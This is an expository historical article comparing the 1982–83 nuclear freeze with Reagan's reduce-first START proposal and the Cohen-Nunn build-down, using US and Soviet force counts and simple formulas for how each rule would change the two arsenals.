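# Build-down and reduce-first proposals as alternatives to a bilateral nuclear freeze

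## The weapons and the freeze dispute of 1982–1983

In the early 1980s, a prominent proposal in American politics called for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons but keep the forces they already had. President Ronald Reagan and several senators from both parties opposed it, arguing that it would hold the United States in a weaker position because many of its weapons were older than their Soviet counterparts and its land-based missiles were exposed to attack. Some of these critics proposed instead that the two countries cut their arsenals first, or retire old weapons as they built new ones. Whether those plans met the objection better than a freeze depends on how the two arsenals compared at the time, which depends on what one counts.

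### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

The United States and the Soviet Union each had three kinds of strategic weapons, which could strike the other's home territory. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from land, in 1983 usually from a hardened underground silo. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a submarine that can stay hidden at sea for months. Heavy bombers carry bombs and short-range missiles, and the American ones were just beginning to carry air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), small pilotless jets that fly the last long stretch to the target. Americans called the combination the triad. The silo missiles were the most accurate and the easiest to command, but could not move. Bombers could take off on warning and turn back, but needed hours to arrive.

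A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or aircraft, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive that reaches the target. When each missile carried a single warhead, the numbers of missile launchers and missile warheads were nearly equal. They diverged in the 1970s, when both countries built MIRVed missiles, which carry several warheads that can each strike a different target. (MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle.) The clearest case is the American submarine force, which had 656 missile launchers in both 1967 and 1979, while its warheads increased from 656 to 5,088 (Norris, Arkin and Cochran, *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, 1987). The treaties of the 1970s nonetheless mostly limited launchers, because satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside.

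Treaty negotiators got around this by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile. Lehman noted in *Senator Cohen's Arms Control Proposal*, a memorandum he wrote as a Defense Department official, that SALT II credited every Soviet SS-18 missile with ten warheads. The United States signed SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons, in 1979 but never ratified it. Warheads that a treaty attributes to a force this way are called accountable warheads, and the force may actually carry fewer warheads than that.

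Throw-weight is the total weight of the warheads, decoys and other aids for getting past defenses that a missile can send towards its targets. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones. This mattered in the freeze dispute because Soviet ICBMs were larger than American ones.

### The two forces in 1983

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) provides the most convenient public comparison, in round figures. Reagan asked the commission in January 1983 to review American strategic weapons. Most people called it the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser.

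| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | nearly 1,400 | 1,047 |
| ICBM warheads | over 5,000 | about 2,150 |
| Missile submarines | 62 | 34 |
| SLBM launchers | 950 | 568 |
| SLBM warheads | almost 2,000 | about 5,000 |
| Heavy bombers | about 150 | about 330 |

The two rows of missile warheads add up to nearly equal totals, roughly 7,000 Soviet and 7,150 American. But about seven in ten of the Soviet warheads were on land, compared with about three in ten of the American ones. The Soviet lead on land was even larger in throw-weight, about four to one, and more than 600 of the newer Soviet missiles had payloads at least as large as that of the MX, the ten-warhead ICBM the United States was planning to build.

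The United States led at sea and in the air. The commission judged American submarines quieter than Soviet ones and American anti-submarine methods better, though it thought the gap was narrowing. Norris and colleagues report that the Soviet navy kept only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any given time, compared with more than 60 percent for the American navy, a difference the table does not show. In the bomber row, the American total combines about 270 B-52s with about 60 smaller FB-111s, and the Soviet total leaves out the Backfire, a bomber that American analysts disagreed about and that the SALT treaties did not count.

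Estimates for 1983 disagree about which side had more warheads in total. *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Cavaiola and Dombey, 1983), gave about 8,800 American and 9,000 Soviet warheads, a slight Soviet lead. Norris and colleagues counted 10,802 American and 9,190 Soviet warheads at the end of that year, a large American lead. Most of the disagreement must lie in the bombers, because the figures for American missile warheads nearly match. Norris and colleagues credit American bombers with 3,520 weapons, and they explain that the Defense Department's published totals were lower partly because they left out weapons in reserve for a second flight. They assumed that each Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could, or as SALT allowed, but conceded that some carried fewer. A difference of a few hundred warheads in either direction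 was therefore smaller than the uncertainty in the counts.

The table also leaves out the age of the weapons, which was the main issue for critics of the freeze. More than half of the Soviet ICBMs had entered service after the last American one. The newest B-52s dated from the early 1960s. The commission also thought that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos with part of its ICBM force, and that the United States could not do the same to Soviet silos.

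The weapons plan that Reagan announced in October 1981 included 100 MX missiles, 100 B-1B bombers, 132 of the later "stealth" bombers, some 3,200 air-launched cruise missiles and a fleet of 20 Trident submarines, most of which would get a new and more accurate missile. Cavaiola and Dombey calculated that the program would raise the American total from 8,800 warheads to about 14,000 by 1990. They also reported that the Soviet total had more than quadrupled in about ten years, and that without arms control it could double again by the mid-1990s. If both projections had held, a freeze would have kept the United States from adding about 5,000 warheads and the Soviet Union from adding about 9,000. This comparison favors the freeze but doesn't settle the matter, because the American programs were also meant to replace aging and vulnerable weapons.

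### The freeze proposal and the charge against it

The freeze proposal began with Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts. In 1979, American peace groups were already campaigning for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both countries. She set out the idea in a short 1980 paper, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race."

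The freeze had no single authoritative text, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a survey of arms control proposals from the period. Forsberg's version, the most detailed, would have ended the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons; the testing and assembly of warheads; the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles; and the building of new aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. It would also have stopped modernization, the replacement or upgrading of weapons with newer types. Each side could still have repaired its weapons, replaced a worn-out missile with another of the same type, and built a new submarine to replace an old one, provided it carried existing missiles. The freeze did not cover non-nuclear air defenses and anti-submarine forces, an omission that critics stressed.

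Supporters saw the freeze as a first step toward reductions. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution for a "mutual and verifiable freeze," to be followed by major reductions "through annual percentages or equally effective means." They believed the two forces were already roughly equal, so stopping at once would preserve the balance and block a new generation of missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's silos. Critics pointed out that the reductions would need a second negotiation, and that a country content with the frozen levels might see no reason to finish it.

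The freeze was popular. Nearly all peace groups backed it, along with mainstream religious, professional and labor organizations (Arms Control Association, 2010). In an AP/NBC poll of April 1982, 74 percent of respondents favored a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 percent opposed it. The Democratic Party endorsed the freeze in July, and in November voters approved some form of it on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where it appeared, according to the National Academies. In May, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also called for a freeze.

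At a press conference on 31 March 1982, Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority," which made a freeze disadvantageous and even dangerous to the United States, and that a freeze would leave Moscow with no incentive to reduce (Reagan Library, 1982). In a speech a year later, he added that a freeze would prevent overdue modernization and "leave our aging forces increasingly vulnerable" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). This is the lock-in charge, the objection that a rule fixes one side in a disadvantage it could otherwise have removed.

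The commission's figures support the claim of a Soviet lead in land-based missiles, but not of a lead across the board. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* remarked that Reagan had gone well beyond anything his recent predecessors had said about American inferiority. The Soviet Union had also objected to a freeze on these grounds. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, it rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze on strategic weapons, arguing that it would be frozen into inferiority.

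### The alternatives

Reagan and Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner preferred to begin with cuts. The senators' rival resolution called for a freeze after both sides had reduced their arsenals to equal and much lower levels. Reagan turned this reduce-first position into a negotiating proposal in a speech at Eureka College, *Address by President Reagan* (Reagan, 1982). He proposed an equal ceiling on ballistic missile warheads, at least a third below then-current levels, with no more than half of the permitted warheads on land. American negotiators presented this plan at the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START).

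Senator William Cohen, a Republican, proposed letting each side modernize its weapons if it made reductions in return. In a newspaper article, which Lehman quotes, he suggested that the two countries accept the SALT II levels and then eliminate two older weapons for every new one they added. Cohen called this a build-down, and Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, became its other main sponsor.

The Scowcroft Commission was more concerned with the kind of missile than with the number. It recommended that the United States design a small ICBM with one warhead, which would be a less rewarding target than a large missile with ten. It also recommended seeking agreements that would encourage the Soviet Union to move in the same direction. In the meantime, it wanted 100 MX missiles deployed in existing silos.

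| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their freeze resolution |
| 9 May 1982 | Reagan sets out his START proposal at Eureka College |
| 3 January 1983 | Cohen publishes "A Guaranteed Arms Build-Down" in the *Washington Post* |
| 6 April 1983 | The Scowcroft Commission delivers its report |
| 4 October 1983 | Reagan announces that the United States will offer a build-down in START |

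The plans overlapped, and by the last of these dates they had partly merged. In late April 1983, Senators Cohen, Nunn and Charles Percy wrote to Reagan in support of the commission's report. Their letter, summarized in a second *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian, also asked him to adopt the two-for-one rule, now stated in warheads, and to start work on the small missile at once. In the October announcement (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan said his negotiators would propose a "mutual, guaranteed build-down" of ballistic missile warheads, with a parallel one for bombers, and he named a member of the commission to the delegation.

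Congress voted several times on the freeze and its rivals, always in nonbinding resolutions. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202 and chose a text that put reductions first. The House moved toward the freeze after the November elections. It refused to substitute the build-down for the freeze, by 229 to 190 according to the Federation of American Scientists, and on 4 May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Opponents had attached so many amendments that both camps claimed to have won. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The Senate set the freeze aside on 31 October, by 58 to 40. It then voted 84 to 13 to keep the build-down under consideration, on the understanding that the sponsors would withdraw it, so the senators never voted on the build-down itself.

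## What it means for an arms rule to lock in a disadvantage

Reagan had no objection in principle to halting the arms race. A freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability," he said in an address of 17 April 1982 that the Reagan Library (1982) has published, but in his view the two countries were not equal. The lock-in charge is therefore a claim about circumstances, and it has four premises:

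1. One side is behind in something that matters.
2. The weapons it plans to build would close the gap.
3. The rule would stop it from building them.
4. The rule would leave the other side's lead in place.

If all four conditions hold, the side that is behind has a reason to refuse the rule. The same test applies to any country, and to a percentage cut or a build-down as well as a freeze. But all four conditions must concern the same gap. For example, a country with old bombers can't object that a rule locks in its disadvantage in bombers if the only weapons it wants to build are more accurate missiles.

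### The premises and the objections to them

Reagan's best evidence for the first premise was the age of the two arsenals. In a speech in Los Angeles on 31 March 1983, he said that three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads were on missiles or aircraft no more than five years old, while three-quarters of American ones were on systems at least fifteen years old (Reagan Library, 1983). He had gone further in a televised address on 22 November 1982, claiming a Soviet advantage in "virtually every measure of military power" (Reagan Library, 1982).

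In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) listed Soviet leads in launchers, throw-weight and newer weapons, and American leads in ICBM accuracy and total warheads. They wrote that a freeze would make all of these advantages and disadvantages more permanent.

Many supporters of the freeze replied that the gaps did not matter, because either country could destroy the other even after being attacked. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, said at the Federation of American Scientists' *Hearings* (1982) that once a country has enough warheads, having two or three times as many makes no apparent difference. The Texas Observer (1982), reporting on the freeze campaign, quoted a statement that both forces were partly vulnerable but neither side could disarm the other by striking first.

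Critics answered with a scenario known as the window of vulnerability. In it, Soviet ICBMs destroy most of the American ICBMs in their silos. The United States still has its submarines and bombers, but critics argued that their weapons are not accurate enough to destroy hardened military targets. The president can therefore only attack cities, and the Soviet Union would then attack American cities. Foreseeing this, the president might not retaliate at all. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the main worry was perhaps less an actual attack than the political leverage the Soviet Union might gain from being able to launch one.

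At the 1982 hearings, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, disputed that such an attack could be limited. Robert Dean, a State Department official, had cited an old estimate with a low end of 800,000 casualties. Von Hippel pointed out that reviewers had later raised the estimate to between 2 and 20 million. He doubted that any president would hold back the submarines after so many casualties.

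The argument that a country could still retaliate is a strong answer to a gap in numbers but a weaker one to a gap in vulnerability, because a country can only retaliate with weapons that survive. In 1983, with more than 60 percent of its missile submarines at sea, the United States would have had roughly 3,000 warheads beyond the reach of an attack on silos and bases. Force numbers can't settle the remaining claim, which is about political leverage.

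The second premise, that planned weapons would close the gap, depends on what the other side builds in the meantime. If the gap today is G, and the leader then adds S weapons while the follower adds U, the later gap is G + S − U. A freeze keeps the gap at G, so it locks in a numerical disadvantage only if the follower would have outbuilt the leader. The Congressional Budget Office study instead projected that the Soviet lead would grow from about 200 warheads to about 4,000. An issue brief from the Congressional Research Service (1982) similarly described adding American ICBMs as impractical, because the Soviet Union could add silo-destroying warheads much faster.

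The Soviet Union kept building while it was in the lead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* reported that the Soviets began more new bases for the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, in 1984 than in any earlier year, and that they were modernizing just as intensely at sea.

The second premise is most convincing for age, because a country can replace its old bombers whatever its rival does. It is least convincing for vulnerability, because a new missile in an old silo is as exposed as the one it replaced, and the Scowcroft Commission wanted to put the MX in existing silos. Dean told the hearings that the MX and the Trident II, the planned submarine missile, were meant above all to be harder to destroy. Von Hippel replied that the Trident II differed from its predecessor mainly in its ability to destroy silos. Later in the decade, Air & Space Forces Magazine's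 *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* still described mobile basing as a future remedy for the vulnerability of American forces.

On the third premise, a complete freeze would have stopped much of Reagan's strategic program. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that it would suspend at least three of the program's five parts (bombers, MX basing and submarines) and affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion he requested for strategic forces in fiscal 1983.

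But a freeze can have exceptions. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983), Christopher Paine of the federation's staff outlined an agreement that would let each side deploy one new type of bomber, as long as neither the number of bombers nor their total payload rose. He also spoke of "equalization provisions" to bring the two forces closer in age. William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment asked why he still called this a freeze. Paine answered that the agreement would stop every current American program except the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. Exceptions like these would remove much of the complaint about old bombers, but not the one about ICBMs.

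The fourth premise is that the leader keeps its lead. Supporters of the freeze argued that a ban on missile tests would gradually erode the most worrying part of that lead. A country planning to destroy a thousand silos in one attack needs far more confidence in its missiles' accuracy than one retaliating against cities, and that confidence would fade without tests. The National Academies reported that critics expected the gap to grow instead, because Forsberg's freeze left air defenses and anti-submarine forces free to improve. American bombers and submarines would have faced these improving defenses with the same weapons. The House resolution of May 1983 met this objection by adding air defenses and threats to missile submarines to the freeze, but this made the agreement harder to verify and negotiate.

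### Numbers, age, composition and vulnerability

In these arguments, an arms rule can lock in at least four different things, and it may lock in one while changing another.

The simplest disadvantage an arms rule can lock in is numerical. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, did this openly by allowing the United States 1,710 missile launchers and the Soviet Union 2,348. The American lead in MIRVed missiles offset this gap by giving the United States more warheads. Which side has the numerical disadvantage can therefore depend on what is counted.

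Under a freeze without replacements, both forces age at the same rate, so the age gap between them stays the same, but the older force wears out first. Reagan made this argument in Los Angeles. Freeze supporters replied that repair could put off the problem for a long time. The National Academies noted that supporters thought 20 to 30 years of maintenance manageable, and that the last B-52s were expected to stay serviceable through the 1990s and perhaps beyond. A freeze that permits like-for-like replacement could even narrow the age gap, since the side with worn-out missiles would be the first to get new copies of them, though the copies would still be old designs.

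Composition is the division of a force among land, sea and air. The Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles and the United States on submarines, partly by choice. Such a difference becomes a disadvantage when a rule limits one category more tightly than the others, or when the weapons in one category become easy to destroy.

Vulnerability is the hardest of the four to handle because it depends on both forces. A country's silos can become more vulnerable, even if they don't change, if the other side's missiles become more accurate or more numerous. Cutting both forces may not reduce this vulnerability. In 1983 the Soviet Union had roughly five ICBM warheads for every American silo, and that ratio would have stayed the same if both countries had halved their entire forces.

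Vulnerability can also be a disadvantage for both sides. Some critics quoted by the National Academies accepted that the two forces were about equal but still opposed a freeze because they thought it would keep both countries dependent on weapons that invited attack. Evidence of parity does not answer this objection, which differs from Reagan's. Paine responded that the two sides should get rid of their most threatening and most vulnerable weapons instead of building safer ones.

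### The rules as formulas

Suppose that one side has A warheads and the other has B, with A the larger number.

| Rule | Totals afterwards | Numerical gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A and B | A − B |
| Equal percentage cut, by a fraction p | (1 − p)A and (1 − p)B | (1 − p)(A − B) |
| Equal ceiling of C, below both totals | C and C | none |
| Replacement ratio r, with m and n new warheads | A − (r − 1)m and B − (r − 1)n | A − B − (r − 1)(m − n) |

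A freeze keeps any existing gap between the two sides' forces. An equal percentage cut shrinks the absolute gap but keeps the ratio. If both sides cut by half, forces of 12,000 and 8,000 become 6,000 and 4,000. The gap falls from 4,000 to 2,000, but the larger force is still one and a half times the size of the smaller. Paine's outline included an equal percentage cut of 7.5 percent a year, which would roughly halve the SALT II limits in ten years.

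An equal ceiling removes the numerical gap by requiring unequal cuts. With a ceiling of 5,000, the side with 12,000 warheads gives up 7,000 and the side with 8,000 gives up 3,000. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that SALT II's common ceiling of 2,250 launchers would have done this on a small scale, cutting the Soviet force significantly and the American force minimally. The side that has to cut more will object, as the Soviet Union did to Reagan's START proposal.

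A replacement ratio applies to changes in a force. If a side must retire r old warheads for each new one, each new warhead lowers its total by r − 1. A side that starts with W warheads and deploys n new ones ends with W − (r − 1)n. At 2:1, the total falls by one for each new warhead. At 3:2, where r is 1.5, it falls by one for every two new warheads.

A side that replaces its whole force must retire all W old warheads and may deploy W/r new ones, which is half the original force at 2:1 and two-thirds at 3:2. A side that deploys nothing new keeps all W. Under the last formula in the table, therefore, two sides that start equal stay equal only if they deploy the same number of new warheads.

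### An invented example

Two imaginary countries have 10,000 weapons each. In Country A, 80 percent of the weapons are modern, and in Country B only 20 percent are. The table shows each country's total, with the number of modern weapons in parentheses.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10,000 (8,000) | 10,000 (2,000) |
| 2:1 ratio, both replace all old weapons | 9,000 (9,000) | 6,000 (6,000) |
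| 2:1 ratio, only B replaces its old weapons | 10,000 (8,000) | 6,000 (6,000) |
| Equal ceiling of 5,000, no new weapons | 5,000 (5,000) | 5,000 (2,000) |
| Equal ceiling of 5,000, one-for-one replacement allowed | 5,000 (5,000) | 5,000 (5,000) |

Under the 2:1 ratio, Country A retires 2,000 old weapons and builds 1,000 new ones, while Country B retires 8,000 and builds 4,000. A's force shrinks by a tenth and B's by two-fifths. In general, under a ratio of r:1, a side that replaces all its old weapons has a net loss equal to (r − 1)/r of their number, so the side with the most left to modernize loses the most. A's earlier modernization required no reductions because it took place before the rule existed. Reagan complained that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its fifteen-year buildup, and a replacement ratio has some of the same effect.

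B is worse off if A does nothing, because A can keep all 10,000 weapons while B falls to 6,000. Lehman sent the White House essentially this objection to Cohen's plan. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, who opposed Reagan's policy, also warned Senators Kennedy and Hatfield in a letter that the build-down could create new inequalities in warhead totals if one side modernized more than the other.

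Even so, B may prefer the ratio to a freeze. Under the freeze, A has four times as many modern weapons as B. If both sides replace their old weapons at 2:1, A has only one and a half times as many. B exchanges a large gap in age for a smaller gap in numbers, and it gains if an old weapon is worth less than half a modern one. If an old weapon is worth exactly half, B's force has the same value under either rule. If it is worth more, B does better to keep its old weapons, which the ratio permits. But those weapons wear out, so a country with an aging force would eventually have to replace them and accept a smaller force.

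The equal ceiling avoids this problem. If each country retires its oldest weapons first, A ends with 5,000 modern weapons, and B with 2,000 modern and 3,000 old ones. B's force is still older, but if the agreement allows one-for-one replacement, B can replace its 3,000 old weapons without reducing its total any further. Both countries can then end with 5,000 modern weapons. To get there, A has to scrap 3,000 modern weapons and B none, so the country with the newer force is now the one with reason to refuse.

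## Deep cuts to equal ceilings: Reagan's START proposal

In his speech at Eureka College, Reagan described the START proposal in fractions. Five days later he gave his officials the numbers in a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1982). In the first phase, each side would keep at most 850 ballistic missiles on land and at sea combined, carrying no more than 5,000 warheads, of which at most 2,500 could be on ICBMs. In the second phase, both sides would reduce their missile throw-weight to an equal level below the U.S. level at the time.

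### What the ceilings required

*Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a briefing for Congress (Wrenn, 1982), gives the administration's estimates of the cuts. The table adds the starting levels they imply.

| Ceiling for each side | Soviet force | American force | Soviet cut | American cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 missile warheads | 7,400 | 7,452 | 2,400 | 2,452 |
| 2,500 ICBM warheads | 5,500 | 2,152 | 3,000 | none |
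| 850 missiles | 2,348 | 1,596 | 1,498 | 746 |
| About 1.8 million kg of throw-weight (second phase) | 5 million kg | 1.8 million kg | 3.2 million kg | none |

The ceiling on total warheads would have required almost equal cuts from the two countries, because they started from almost the same number. But only the Soviet Union would have had to cut ICBM warheads to meet the separate ceiling on them. It would have had to remove 3,000 warheads from its land-based missiles, though it could then have added about 600 at sea, so its total would have fallen by only 2,400. The United States was already below the ICBM ceiling and could even have added 348 warheads on land if it had made a deeper cut at sea.

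Reagan's advisers had argued over what to count. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Reagan in April 1982 that throw-weight was the best overall measure of a missile force, according to the *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The State Department wanted limits on launchers, heavy missiles and ICBM warheads. Wrenn reported that Secretary of State Alexander Haig won approval for an opening offer closer to earlier treaties, which left throw-weight for the second phase.

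Reagan's directive still addressed throw-weight in the first phase, with a secret goal of bringing the Soviet total below 2.5 million kg, about half the existing level, by limiting the missiles that carried it. In June his national security adviser, William Clark (1982), wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)* that the critical issue still open was how to treat the SS-18, the ten-warhead Soviet heavy missile.

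Reagan settled the limits on heavy and medium missiles on 10 July in another White House directive. Of the 850 missiles, no more than 210 could be heavy or medium ICBMs, and no more than 110 of those could be heavy. The medium group included the SS-19, a newer Soviet missile with six warheads. The limit of 110 kept heavy missiles at about 13 percent of the Soviet force, the same share as the existing 308 of 2,348. Reagan also approved a ban on new types of heavy missile in the first phase and a ban on all heavy missiles in the second.

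Strobe Talbott reported in Time's *At the other Geneva arms talks, the U.S. digs in* that the American list of demands had grown longer since the talks began. He thought this was unusual, because negotiators normally open with a one-sided offer and then soften it.

### The case for cutting first

The administration objected that a freeze would preserve the Soviet lead in ICBM warheads, which was about 3,350. The START ceiling would have limited that lead to 348, and the United States could have closed even that gap by adding warheads of its own. At the April meeting Weinberger made the same objection to equal reductions, arguing that unless Moscow cut more than Washington, an agreement would "freeze their superiority."

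Reagan singled out ICBMs because he considered them a sudden threat, as well as because the Soviet Union led in them. He told his advisers that bombers took 12 hours to arrive and that submarine missiles were less accurate. A country that fears losing its missiles within half an hour might launch them too early in a crisis. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union should cut more because it had more of the weapons suited to a surprise attack, even if its total arsenal was no larger than the American one.

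To persuade Moscow to give up so much, the administration relied on the weapons it was about to build. Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator, told Time that the Soviet Union would "pay now and buy later." It would give up its large ICBMs and in return face fewer new American weapons later in the decade. Without a treaty, he said, there might be twice as many Trident II warheads. A freeze would have halted both these programs and Soviet ones, leaving the United States with less to offer in exchange for reductions. But Talbott observed that Washington had not yet offered specific limits on its future weapons to match the specific cuts it wanted in existing Soviet ones.

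In his televised address of November 1982, Reagan also said that the United States had frozen its number of ICBMs in 1965 while the Soviet Union went on building. That is evidence against relying on Soviet restraint without an agreement, but it has little bearing on a freeze that would have bound both countries.

The cuts would not have made American silos safer, which was a weakness by the administration's own standard. Wrenn noted that the number of Soviet warheads available for each silo might even rise, and that officials accepted this and hoped a new way of basing the MX would solve the problem.

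Officials also disagreed about how much the throw-weight gap mattered. In January 1983 Clark sent Reagan a paper summarizing their dispute over whether to merge the two phases. Those who wanted to keep the phases separate pointed out that more accurate missiles needed less throw-weight to destroy a target. They added that nobody thought the Soviet Union was two and a half times as strong as the United States, although it had about two and a half times the throw-weight.

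### What forces might remain

A month after the Eureka speech, Tinajero (1982) projected the forces each country might keep. *President Reagan's START Proposal*, written for the Congressional Research Service, assumes that reductions begin in 1984 and that both sides reach the ceilings of 850 missiles and 5,000 warheads by the end of 1988. In its projection, the MX enters service in 1986 and the Trident II in 1989, each with ten warheads. The Soviet Union retires at least 250 ICBMs and 100 SLBMs a year until it meets the limits, and the United States retires all its older missile submarines by the end of 1990. The table shows the result for 1992 if the United States builds 100 MX missiles.

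| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 370 (300 SS-19s, 70 SS-18s) | 470 (370 Minuteman IIIs, 100 MXs) |
| ICBM warheads | 2,500 | 2,110 |
| SLBMs | 472 | 288 (all Trident IIs) |
| SLBM warheads | 2,452 | 2,880 |
| All missiles | 842 | 758 |
| All missile warheads | 4,952 | 4,990 |

In a second version, the United States builds 200 MX missiles with eight warheads each. It then has 2,500 warheads on 500 ICBMs and 2,400 on 336 SLBMs. These versions are illustrations rather than forecasts, because many other mixes of missiles would have met the same ceilings.

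Tinajero's list of criticisms of the proposal included doubt that Moscow would scrap 1,498 of its 2,348 missiles while Washington scrapped only 770. The Soviet Union would have lost 64 percent of its missiles and the United States 48 percent. These cuts would bring each side exactly to the ceiling of 850, so they differ slightly from the reductions in the projection. The American cut is 24 larger than the one Wrenn gave later in the year because it starts from a slightly larger force.

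The net figures don't show how much of the American force would have been new. Tinajero's figure of 770 starts from 1,620 missiles, of which only the 370 Minuteman IIIs remain in the 1992 projection. The United States would therefore have retired 1,250 missiles and built 388. About 78 percent of its missile warheads would have been on the MX and the Trident II, neither of which was in service in 1982. For missiles, this would have answered the complaint that American forces were aging. The projection shows no new Soviet ICBMs, but the proposal would not have banned them altogether.

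Cavaiola and Dombey similarly found that the United States could complete its modernization program under START if it first retired enough older weapons and relaxed the missile limit to make room for a small ICBM. The treaty might leave the United States with 15 to 20 percent fewer warheads after a Soviet attack, but almost as many that could destroy silos. It would save about $16 billion through 2000, a few percent of the cost of strategic forces. Wrenn quoted critics who said the United States would cut only weapons it would have to retire within several years anyway.

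In the projection, the cuts reduce the American missile submarine fleet from 32 to 12, with six to eight on patrol in peacetime, so losing one might mean losing an eighth of the warheads at sea. Tinajero noted that Soviet forces would still have to search the same area of ocean, and that each submarine would be no easier to find at first. If the Soviet navy found one, however, it could concentrate on fewer others. The United States could have 27 submarines if it put six warheads instead of ten on each Trident II and kept only 30 Minuteman IIIs. That fleet would cost considerably more, and Tinajero doubted that American shipyards could build it by the end of 1992.

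### The Soviet objection

Soviet officials calculated a far harsher result for their own force. In a confidential report dated 31 January 1983, *Information on the Results of the Second Round of Soviet-American Negotiations*, they wrote that the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBMs and could retain only 100 modern ones if it accepted every American limit on land-based missiles. It would have to destroy the rest, more than 90 percent of the force.

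Tinajero's projection left 370 Soviet ICBMs because it applied only the first-phase ceilings and appeared a month before Reagan approved the limits on larger missiles in July. All 370 were SS-18s or SS-19s, so the July limits would have reduced them to 210, including 110 SS-18s. The second-phase ban on heavy missiles would then have removed the SS-18s, leaving 100 ICBMs. The Soviet officials did not show their calculation, but they said they had combined both phases, and this subtraction gives their figure of 100.

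Their claim that the Soviet Union would have to give up all its other ICBMs was probably exaggerated. The special limits applied to heavy and medium missiles, but Tinajero counted 578 older SS-11s and SS-13s, which were light missiles with one warhead each. The Soviet Union could have kept some of these, or built new light missiles, within the ceilings on total missiles and throw-weight. But it could have kept at most a small part of the modern force it had spent most of the previous decade building.

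The officials' second complaint was that the proposal left out weapons in which the United States led. They wrote that Washington wanted to reduce its missile warheads from 7,500 to 5,000 while putting about 4,000 nuclear cruise missiles on bombers. If nothing else changed, the American arsenal would grow by 1,500 warheads. It would grow by about 700 under the Congressional Budget Office's figure of 3,200 air-launched cruise missiles. Both estimates overstate the increase if the cruise missiles replace bombs that the same aircraft already carry.

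The American military had also privately projected an increase. At the April 1982 meeting, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed Reagan a chart in which American warhead numbers rose even if the Soviet Union accepted the proposals then under discussion. Jones said that the targets in existing war plans required 13,000 to 15,000 weapons, while the United States had 9,000. He warned that the public might therefore conclude that the administration was not seeking significant reductions. Weinberger replied that those requirements assumed no limits on Soviet forces. Jones's chart predated the final offer, but it suggests that the Soviet complaint was more than propaganda.

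The Soviet officials also rejected the idea that ICBMs were uniquely dangerous. They pointed out that an ICBM took about 30 minutes to arrive, whereas a submarine missile launched from nearby waters could arrive much sooner. They also argued that the Trident II would be as accurate as an ICBM and that cruise missiles could approach undetected. The cruise missile argument is weaker than the one about the Trident II, because a weapon that needs hours to reach a silo is poorly suited to destroying missiles before they can launch. The administration had left submarine missiles out of the special limits because they were less able to destroy silos, but it was building the Trident II, which would be able to destroy them.

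### The offer of 1,800 missiles and bombers

In the summer of 1982, the Soviet Union made its own proposal, which would limit each side to 1,800 ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers combined by 1990. The Soviet report described this as 25 percent below the initial level in SALT II, while Wrenn put it at 20 percent below the treaty's ceilings, apparently using the lower limit of 2,250 that would have followed. The number of warheads on these weapons would also fall to an equal level, to be negotiated. The proposal would ban cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km and restrict modernization as tightly as possible.

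Wrenn estimated that the ceiling would reduce the Soviet missile and bomber force by about 26 percent and the American one by about 7 percent. Moscow was therefore willing to make the larger cut, but it resisted one concentrated on its best ICBMs. A ceiling on launchers would have let it retire older missiles with one warhead and keep newer ones with six or ten. The following year, its negotiators proposed detailed limits on MIRVed missiles. American officials calculated that these limits would allow more than 11,000 missile warheads, including 6,800 on MIRVed ICBMs. Both totals were above existing Soviet levels, although in its offer Moscow had also promised an agreed limit on warheads.

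The Soviet Union also wanted a freeze on strategic weapons during the talks. Brezhnev had proposed on 18 May 1982 that it begin as soon as negotiations did. Officials argued in the January report that a freeze would stop the arms race at once and make a settlement easier. But it would also have denied Washington the new weapons it hoped to use as leverage in negotiating over the Soviet ICBM lead. According to Wrenn, Moscow did not explicitly tie the freeze to its offer of 1,800, and Soviet negotiators reportedly accepted that they would have to compromise on modernization.

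### Equal ceilings and unequal coverage

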